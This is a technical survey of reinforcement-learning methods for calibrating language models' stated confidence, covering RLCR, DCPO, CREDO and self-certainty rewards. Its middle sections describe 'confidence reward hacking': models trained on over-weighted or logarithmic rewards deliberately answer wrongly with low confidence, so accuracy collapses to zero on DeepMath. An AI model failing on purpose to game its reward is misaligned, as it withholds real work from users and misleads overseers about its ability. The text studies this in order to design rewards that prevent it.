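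*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks. It acknowledges that its loss doesn't in theory lead to the right distribution, and treats the output as a useful heuristic. A penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so the reported uncertainty must depend partly on when training stops.

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a way to check such outputs without retraining. The test groups all inputs for which a model reports the same distribution over probabilities, then compares how often the outcome occurs in each group with the distribution's mean. Suppose a model reports a mean of 0.7 for two groups of equal size, one with a narrow spread and one with a wide spread, and the outcome occurs 80% of the time in the narrow group and 60% in the wide one. An ordinary calibration check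 would find no error because the overall rate is 70%, but Hoarau's test would detect both errors.

Hoarau presents the test as a check on the spread itself, because passing is equivalent to a second condition: the variance of the reported distribution must equal the average squared gap between probabilities drawn from it and the observed frequency. That gap, however, is always

variance + (mean − observed frequency)².

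The variance cancels, so the test only requires the mean to be right within each group. A network that reports no spread will therefore pass if its probabilities are well calibrated, even if it learned them from very few examples. The test can reveal wrong probabilities at a particular level of reported uncertainty, but it can't show that the model reports enough uncertainty.

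## Rewarding a language model for the confidence it states

A language model can report its confidence by writing a number from 0 to 100 after its answer, so it needs no extra head. In reinforcement learning, however, one reward usually covers both the answer and the number, so a reward term meant to improve the number can also change the answer.

### Drift under a correctness-only reward

The usual correctness-only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. The reward doesn't directly favor any level of stated confidence, but that confidence can still change during training.

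In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with this reward. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as the calibration error from only those bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

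These last two figures match the paper's averages over five maths tests for confidence calculated from token probabilities, so the drift was probably in those probabilities and not in the confidence the model stated. The results for stated confidence are more mixed. As accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, the calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance. The lower calibration error isn't evidence of better judgement, because a model that always states 95% becomes better calibrated just by getting more answers right.

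Ma and colleagues attribute the drift to the reward itself. They state that, unless training also encourages variety, a policy can earn the maximum reward only by giving probability 1 to a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a policy that splits its probability between two correct responses earns just as much. Since a policy can maximize the reward without collapsing onto one response, the drift must also depend on how training proceeds.

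A model's stated confidence can also drift to either extreme when the reward ignores it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model state its confidence throughout training. When they rewarded it only for correct answers on DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, its average stated confidence rose from about 0.93 to 0.99, while its accuracy reached only 42%. In a discarded run on another data set, its stated confidence settled near 0.1 under the same reward and stayed there for hundreds of updates.

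### Adding a squared-error term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple change called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Write a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

a − (c − a)².

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one gets −0.64. With a confidence of 0.2, the rewards are 0.36 for a right answer and −0.04 for a wrong one.

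Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability that the answer is right. And among answers with correctly stated probabilities, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Both parts follow from the formula for the expected Brier score, which gives an expected reward of

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p, and p² grows with p. The reward still requires an outside check of each answer, unlike schemes that reward only a model's certainty.

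Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two of the ten paragraphs supplied. They removed two paragraphs from each question, so some questions kept both relevant paragraphs and others kept one or neither. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence figure. A comparison model trained only for correctness gave a confidence figure only when tested. The columns for new tasks show averages over six other sets of questions.

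| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

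After training that rewards only correctness, the model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (37%) and on the new tasks (46%). This would happen if the model claimed near-certainty every time, and the AUC of 0.50 is consistent with that.

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On new tasks, its stated confidence still ranked answers about as well, but the average calibration error was 0.21, which is too large to take a stated 80% literally. In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other kinds of question dropped significantly. Damani and colleagues suspect that this preliminary training made the model forget some of what it had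 learned before.

Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, while the correctness-only model scored 40.0% when it also stated its confidence. The AIME has only 30 problems, though, and RLCR was ahead on three of the five maths tests. Across all five, RLCR averaged 56.5% and the correctness-only model averaged 57.4%, or 60.4% when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities instead. On a set of programming problems, RLCR scored 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for the correctness-only model. The researchers attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals, and their own method trains the confidence figure on a separate reward.

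### When a wrong answer earns more

The theorem for RLCR depends on the weight of the squared-error term. With a weight of k, the reward is a − k(c − a)², and a model that tries its best and states c = p expects

p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 1 this is p², as before. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, weight 1 | Expected reward, weight 2 |
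|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A model can always write nonsense and state a confidence of 0, which scores 0 with either weight. An honest attempt always does better than this with weight 1, but with weight 2 it does worse on every question that the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

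The double-weighted reward is still proper for any given answer, but the model also chooses the answer, so it can state low confidence and make that accurate by answering incorrectly. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Grupen kept concept accuracy out of the game-playing agents' reward for a similar reason.

### Conditions for a non-hackable reward

Tan and colleagues generalise the problem to any pair of reward functions, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is

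E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They call a pair non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with c, and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for every p, E(c, p) is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: E(p, p), the expected reward for an honest figure, rises with p.

The proper scoring condition ensures that a model can't raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence, and the best effort condition ensures that it can't do so by failing on purpose. The interpretability condition adds no further restriction because it follows from proper scoring.

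Their main theorem turns these conditions into an easy check. If E(c, p) is highest at c = p, its slope there must be zero:

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

This can hold for every p only if f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, h(c). The slope of E(c, p) with respect to c is then (c − p)h(c). If h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, as proper scoring requires.

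For best effort, differentiate p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) with respect to p. The terms containing f′ and g′ cancel by the equation above, which leaves

f(p) − g(p).

Greater ability therefore increases the reward as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls as c increases, this only needs to be checked near c = 0. For the weighted squared error, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is non-hackable only if k is at most 1.

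The logarithmic score fails this check at any weight. With weight k, a right answer earns 1 + k ln c, which goes to minus infinity as c approaches 0, while a wrong answer earns k ln(1 − c), which approaches 0. With k = 1, deliberate failure earns more than honest effort whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues restrict their theorem to bounded scores. The correctness-only reward, with f = 1 and g = 0, meets only a weak version of the conditions that allows ties. Deliberate failure never earns more than honest effort, but every stated confidence earns the same.

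Non-hackable rewards can also be understood through a quiz format proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t) for some threshold t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 75%. Someone who states a confidence of c is in effect choosing to answer in every quiz with a threshold below c and to abstain in the rest.

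Averaging the scores over many thresholds gives a reward that meets at least the weak conditions. Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward has this form, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t), which emphasises the lenient quizzes, gives RLCR's reward. Equal weights give f(c) = c for right answers and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, a reward that penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than RLCR's does.

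### Hackable rewards in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on small models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They used two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath), the original HotpotQA, and a modified version similar to the one used for RLCR. The modified version keeps both relevant paragraphs for easy questions, one for medium questions and neither for hard questions. They treated an unreadable confidence figure as the worst possible value, so the model could not gain by leaving it out.

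The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 after 500 updates, for easy, medium and hard questions in that order. The original HotpotQA's test set contains only hard questions.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Squared error, weight 1 (RLCR) | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
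| Squared error, weight 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Logarithmic score, weight 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
| Squared error without a correctness term | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

The model answered about 18% of easy DeepMath questions correctly before this training. Its accuracy rose to 53% after correctness-only training but fell to zero with the double-weighted squared error. On the modified HotpotQA, the double weight reduced accuracy relative to correctness-only training by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This pattern would be expected if the model stops trying to answer the questions it is least likely to get right. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

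Yet the same reward did almost no harm on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs, but the model's starting accuracy may explain the difference. With weight 2 and stated confidence c, a right answer earns 4c − 1 more than a wrong one, so it earns more only if c is above 0.25. The model began DeepMath with an accuracy of 16%. If its stated confidence falls to 0.16 before its accuracy improves, a right answer earns −0.41 and a wrong one −0.05, and training then makes right answers less likely. On HotpotQA it began at 44%, so right answers would still earn more if its confidence matched its accuracy. BigMath, at 25%, is a borderline case, though the model already solved 45% of its easy problems.

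Results for the other models match the theory less closely. On the modified HotpotQA, the double weight reduced the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 37%, compared with 44% for correctness-only training. The same model showed no sign of hacking on DeepMath, where its accuracy rose from 33% to 69% with the double weight and 79% with the logarithmic score, but only to 45% with the correctness-only reward. Invalid formatting was common in the DeepMath runs, so they are poor evidence for ranking the rewards. With Google's Gemma 4 E2B, the double-weighted squared error reduced accuracy on the modified HotpotQA from 40% to 30%, but the logarithmic score did not reduce it, although in theory that score is more hackable.

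A hackable reward can also be harmless if the model can't state the confidence levels at which hacking would increase its reward. With a weight of about 0.19, the logarithmic score favours wrong answers only at confidences below 1/203. The experiments treated a stated confidence of 0 as 1/202, just above that limit, and Qwen2.5's accuracy stayed close to the results from rewarding correctness alone on all four data sets.

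### Abstaining as a wrong answer

Models often failed by declining to answer. On the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, which lack both relevant paragraphs, Qwen3 abstained 6% of the time after correctness-only training, 25% with RLCR's reward and 53% with the double weight, as judged by another language model. Even the correctness-only model got only 21% of these questions right, and many users would prefer "not enough information" to a guess that is wrong about four times out of five. Tan and colleagues count every abstention as a wrong answer, so some of what they call hacking could be desirable behaviour.

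They also describe how to encourage abstention by subtracting constants from f and g so that the incentive for best effort fails below a chosen level of p. However, answering becomes worthwhile only at a higher p. With RLCR's reward and a chosen level of 0.3, an honest model's expected reward is (p − 0.3)². At p = 0.5 this is 0.04, but deliberately failing with a confidence of 0 gives 0.09, so abstaining remains the better choice until p reaches 0.6. Adding a reward of 0.09 for explicit abstention to the ordinary RLCR reward would put the threshold at 0.3, because p² exceeds 0.09 only above that point.

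### Non-hackable rewards still differ

On the four data sets, Qwen2.5 trained with RLCR's reward was 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate than with correctness-only training, but much better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.02 on BigMath and from 0.57 to 0.05 on DeepMath. It fell less on the original HotpotQA, from 0.33 to 0.12.

Other non-hackable rewards penalise overstated and understated confidence differently. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the reward that weights all quiz thresholds equally, stating 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05 and stating 0.9 by about 0.13, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards ordered by how strongly they favour erring low, from correctness-only to the equal-threshold reward.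 Models trained with rewards nearer the equal-threshold end were generally less overconfident, though the order was not perfect.

Rewarding caution sometimes reduced accuracy, which the theorem doesn't predict. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 was only 26% accurate with the equal-threshold reward, compared with 42% for correctness-only training, even though trying to answer correctly earns more reward under both. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence made the initially overconfident model favour responses with lower stated confidence. Those responses were also less likely to be right, which left fewer correct answers to learn from. The theorem identifies the best policy under a reward, but training may reach that policy slowly or not at all.

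### What a calibrated figure shows

Calibration describes an average over a particular mix of questions. On BigMath as a whole, Qwen2.5 trained with RLCR's reward had a calibration error of 0.02. But it was overconfident on the hard third of the problems, where it stated an average confidence of 50% and got 31% right, and underconfident on the easy third, where it stated 86% and got 95% right. After the collapse on DeepMath, the calibration error was even lower, at about 0.005, because the model stated the lowest possible confidence and was wrong nearly every time.

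There is better evidence that stated confidence responds to what makes an answer uncertain. After training with RLCR's reward, Qwen2.5's average stated confidence on the modified HotpotQA fell from 63% to 46% and then to 34% as relevant paragraphs were removed, while its accuracy fell from 63% to 42% and then to 20%. When training rewarded only correctness, its stated confidence fell just from 99% to 94%.

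This still doesn't establish that the stated confidence reflects the internal state that produced the answer. A model can detect from the prompt that paragraphs are missing, so it could learn that it usually gets such questions wrong and state low confidence without drawing on anything that happened while it was answering. Its stated confidence would match its accuracy just as well as if it had drawn on its own reasoning.

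A method gets more reward if it predicts correctness better, but the difference can be tiny. Under RLCR, a model gets more reward on average by stating the right probability for each case than by stating the average for all of them. The gain equals the variance of those probabilities. If half the questions have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, telling them apart adds 0.16 to the average reward. Telling apart two attempts at one question, with chances of 70% and 60%, adds only 0.0025. Training therefore rewards a model mainly for recognising hard questions, as it did with PPO critics.

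The BigMath results suggest that stated confidence predicts correctness partly because it varies with the difficulty of the problem. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82 over all the problems, but only 0.68 to 0.72 within each of the three difficulty levels. The lower values are still well above chance, so stated confidence reflects more than these broad levels. It could still reflect finer differences between questions rather than differences between attempts at the same question.

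In some discarded runs, the stated confidence clearly conflicted with the model's own analysis. Trained with RLCR's reward, Qwen2.5 correctly named a television production company, explained that the answer came directly from one of the supplied sources, and then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think that the model misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that the reward reinforced the mistake because low figures earned more reward early in training. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. The written analysis is no more certain than the number to describe the model's internal state.

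Stated confidence also fails the usual intervention test by design. In both sets of experiments, the model writes its confidence after its answer, so changing the confidence can't change the answer. At most, the two can depend on the same internal evidence. Even a perfect score under RLCR would not guarantee this, because the reward compares stated confidence only with whether the answer is right. If one attempt derives an answer carefully and another guesses the same answer, someone who knew the truth would score best by stating the same confidence for both. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR made stated confidence more consistent across attempts that reached the same answer, which is desirable in a forecast but reveals little about how each attempt got there. A more direct test would alter the internal evidence behind an answer, leave the question unchanged, and check whether the stated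 confidence changes accordingly.

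## Training confidence separately from the answer

RLCR rewards the answer and the stated confidence together, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the response. Training can therefore make correct reasoning less likely because of the confidence stated after it. Suppose a model gives two right answers to a question, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.75, which GRPO converts to advantages of 1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the second response less likely, even though its reasoning was sound. If both answers were wrong, with confidences of 0.1 and 0.9, training would make the wrong reasoning in the first response more likely.

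### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals also conflict more directly. For a single question, let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the response's confidence. C is the average confidence and A is the accuracy. They consider an overconfident model (C > A) whose right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The inner product of the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that lowers the calibration loss ℓ is then

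−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative, so the gradients partly oppose each other. (The inner product measures parameter changes by how much they change the policy's probabilities.) Making right responses more likely also makes confident responses more likely, while calibration requires average confidence to fall.

The proof treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as fixed, which matters a great deal. Suppose the model states 0.95 on right answers and 0.90 on wrong ones, and is right half the time. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises average confidence by 0.0005, but it raises accuracy by 0.01, so the gap shrinks. With a squared loss, (C − A)², counting both changes gives an inner product of

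2(C − A) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)),

which is never negative for an overconfident model. RLCR's squared-error term likewise favours right answers over wrong ones whenever the stated confidence is above 0.5. Misplaced credit, as in the example with two right answers, therefore seems a better explanation for any interference.

### Separate credit in DCPO

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), addresses misplaced credit. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens receive one based only on a confidence reward. In the example with two right answers, the reasoning would get an advantage of zero in both responses.

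The confidence reward is −|c − t|, with the target

t = λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × a,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group accuracy is less noisy than a single outcome, but by itself it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same target. With λ = 0.5 and six right answers out of eight, the target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

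This reward is a milder form of the improper linear score. If the model can't tell which six answers are right, its honest confidence is 0.75, which gives an average error of 0.1875. Stating 0.875 reduces the error to 0.125. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the model's accuracy, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover this reward.

They trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five maths tests:

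| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence predictor | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| CCGSPG, which adjusts GRPO using token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |

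DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, but it was 4.3 percentage points more accurate. Combining group accuracy and individual outcomes in the target also helped. Using group accuracy alone raised the calibration error to 0.209, and using individual outcomes alone lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

In other experiments, the effect of a shared reward on accuracy varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B. The model scored 65.3% on maths with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with a correctness-only reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR lowered maths accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for the same model and by 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

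*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate credit in a model that states its confidence before it answers, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy on maths was higher with shared credit (52.8%) than with separate credit (49.9%), the opposite of the DCPO result. But separate credit reduced calibration error from 0.23 to 0.15 on programming problems, which were not part of the training.

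The two rewards also need to operate at the same time. When Li and colleagues trained a model first for correctness and then only for confidence, its responses became very short. Given a simple vector problem, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

### Many answers, few confidence values

Crediting confidence separately from the answer doesn't stop the model from using the same few confidence values for nearly every answer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* with the number of effective levels, 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers given each value. A model that states 0.90 half the time and 0.95 the other half has two effective levels. Qwen3-8B had fewer than ten after training with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO, and right and wrong answers shared the same values. After DCPO training on programming problems, half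 of all answers had the highest confidence value, so no threshold could pick out the most reliable quarter.

Models already concentrate their confidence scores on a few values before calibration training. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68.4% of cases.

Wang and colleagues explain why training doesn't remove it. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ and expects a calibration reward of uᵢ for doing so, the gradient on that value's score is

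πᵢ(uᵢ − average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.9 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The 0.3 output has a much higher expected reward (−0.21 compared with −0.57), but the gradient toward it is only 0.0036. If both outputs were equally likely, the gradient would be 0.09, about 25 times as large. In the paper's own run with RLCR, calibration error fell but the AUC did not rise, because the model mostly moved probability between a few common values.

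Fan and colleagues add that randomness in a written number increases its expected squared error. A model that alternates between 0.6 and 1.0 has the same average as one that always states 0.8, but its expected squared error is 0.04 higher. Training can avoid this extra error by making the number predictable for each response. Different responses could still have different numbers, but in practice they share a number.

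They conclude that no redesign of the reward can remove these drawbacks. However, Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the clustering while still having the model write its confidence as a number. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on its own responses, with confidence figures spread evenly over the scale. This lowered RLCR's calibration error on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUC from 0.82 to 0.86, without reducing accuracy.

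A model's probabilities for each digit also contain more information than the confidence score it writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports at most 12 distinct written scores on any of its data sets, but at least 630 when the score is an average weighted by the digits' probabilities. When Fan and colleagues calculated their baselines' confidence this way, ranking always improved, but calibration often barely changed.

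### CREDO's readout

Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO (confidence readout), doesn't use a written number. The model writes its answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then reaches a confidence slot. Two tokens reserved for this slot, H for "high" and L for "low", determine the confidence:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)) = σ(z_H − z_L).

Here z_H and z_L are the scores that the model converts into the tokens' probabilities, and σ is the S-shaped function used for concept scores. If P(H) is 0.72 and P(L) is 0.08, c is 0.9, regardless of how the model distributes the remaining 0.20 among other tokens.

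Training then fits c directly to a target by minimising (c − t)². The target has the same form as DCPO's, with equal weight on the group's accuracy and the individual outcome. Suppose the answer is wrong but six of the eight answers in its group are right, so t is 0.375. The loss is 0.276, and its slope with respect to z_H − z_L is

2(c − t) × c(1 − c) = 2 × 0.525 × 0.09 = 0.0945.

Gradient descent therefore narrows the gap between the two scores, which lowers c. A sampled number provides no such gradient, so a reward can only make the number the model wrote more or less likely.

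The policy gradient trains only the text. Answer tokens receive credit for correctness and for following the format, and analysis tokens receive credit when c is close to t. This rewards an analysis for leading to a good readout, which doesn't guarantee that the analysis is true.

Squared error avoids the bias in DCPO's absolute error, but the mixed target still changes what c means. With eight responses per question, the c that minimizes expected squared error is 0.5625μ + 0.4375p, where μ is this response's chance of being right and p is the model's average accuracy on the question. If a response has a 90% chance of being right and the model gets the question right half the time, that c is 0.725. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it in return for less noisy targets.

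The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-8B, with separate models for maths and programming.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Code accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
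| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO remained better calibrated than RLCR when the maths model solved programming problems, with a calibration error of 0.138 compared with 0.228. DCPO did much worse than in Ma and colleagues' own tests, and its calibration error on maths was even higher than that of the correctness-only reward.

Fan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using one run for each version:

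| Version | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | Code accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 61.4% | 0.052 |
| No regression on c | 69.6% | 0.241 | 61.1% | 0.172 |
| No written analysis | 70.9% | 0.096 | 58.7% | 0.048 |
| No weighting by the readout | 72.1% | 0.122 | 57.2% | 0.051 |
| Readout trained by reward instead of regression | 69.5% | 0.262 | 58.8% | 0.187 |
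| Correctness-only training with a separate confidence head | 70.2% | 0.106 | 59.9% | 0.125 |

Direct regression accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. On maths, a separate head that had no role in training the answers was nearly as well calibrated as CREDO. The gain in accuracy is more sensitive to the settings. Changing the weight on the regression loss from 0.03 to 0.01 or 0.05 reduced maths accuracy to 71.5% and 70.8% respectively, no better than the 71.7% from correctness-only training in the matching run. Calibration error stayed at or below 0.123 for every positive weight tested.

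### Weighting answers by surprise

CREDO also uses the readout to train the answers. Fan and colleagues reason that a confident mistake or an unexpected success teaches the model more than an outcome it predicted. They therefore multiply each answer's advantage by

w = 1 + κ(|a − c| − group average of |a − c|),

limited to between 0.5 and 2. For maths, κ is 0.25. If the average gap in a group is 0.3, a wrong answer with a readout of 0.9 has a gap of 0.9 and a weight of 1.15. A right answer with the same readout has a weight of 0.95.

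The weight puts much less pressure on the readout than a reward would. If c were the reward, the model could increase its reward by raising c on wrong answers. The weight is always positive, so it changes only the size of an update and can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. With κ = 0.25, it can't change an update by more than a quarter. If all the answers in a group are equally correct and well formatted, their advantages are zero, and the weights have no effect.

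The weighting probably also avoids the upward bias of a maximised critic, because it gives extra weight to suppressing wrong answers with high readouts and reinforcing right answers with low ones. If it biases the readouts, it should make them too low, and the regression on actual outcomes continually corrects this.

The weighting did not harm calibration in Fan and colleagues' experiments. On maths, adding it lowered the calibration error from 0.122 to 0.094 and raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.933. On code, the error barely changed (0.051 without weighting, 0.052 with it), and the AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.869. Even with κ = 1, the errors were 0.108 on maths and 0.049 on code. Each comparison uses a single run.

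Another team's reproduction of CREDO went badly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with an adapted version of the method, without tuning it. On a task based on school maths problems, the average readout of a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 0.606 at step 20 to 1.000 at step 40, when the model's expected accuracy was 0.784. In four of six runs on this task, every readout on the test set was above 0.99995. On another set of questions, the average readout stayed near 0 for most of training in three runs and swung widely in the other three. One of those six runs collapsed to explanations of about four tokens.

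The adaptations, the small models and the lack of tuning could all have contributed, and the results don't show whether the weighting caused the failure. But the loss makes such a failure hard to reverse, because its slope contains the factor c(1 − c). At a readout of 0.99995, the slope for the wrong answer in the earlier example would be about 1,500 times smaller than at 0.9. A log loss doesn't have this problem, because its slope is c − t.

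### Shared parameters

Training confidence with a separate signal can still change how the model solves problems, because the signal updates parameters that the answer also depends on. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that DCPO separates the signals each token receives but still trains both objectives through the same parameters. In CREDO, too, the regression gradient passes from the confidence slot back through the whole model.

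The experiments are consistent with this effect but don't isolate it. Removing the regression lowered CREDO's maths accuracy from 75.3% to 69.6%, although the regression gives the answer tokens no direct credit. Accuracy could have dropped because the regression improves the shared parameters, or because without it the weighting depends on a poorly trained readout. A stop-gradient before the readout, like the one used for variance heads, would help separate these explanations by preventing the regression from changing the rest of the model while keeping the weighting.

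## A model's own certainty as its reward

Rewarding a model's stated confidence requires knowing whether each answer is right. Answer keys are expensive to write, and many tasks have none. Some developers therefore train a language model on its own certainty while writing an answer, or on the agreement among several of its answers. The designated variable is then the whole reward. This reward includes no independent evidence, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on such evidence.

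### Self-certainty and agreement

Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, it is

self-certainty = (1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/nV) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(V pₜ(j)).

Here pₜ(j) is the probability the model gives token j at position t, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a single position would score as follows.

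| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

The formula counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so it rewards a model for giving unlikely tokens very low probability as well as for favoring one token. A model that splits its probability about evenly between two tokens can therefore score higher than one that gives a single token 85%. "Certainty" is only a rough label for this score, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

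Other certainty rewards use the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the probability of the tokens the model wrote, or the gap between the two most likely tokens. Agreement rewards compare whole answers. The best-known method, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), samples several answers to a problem and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common one. This suits maths, where final answers are easy to compare, better than programming, where two correct programs can look different.

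### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which is GRPO with self-certainty instead of correctness as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 maths problems, sampling seven answers to each. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
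|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

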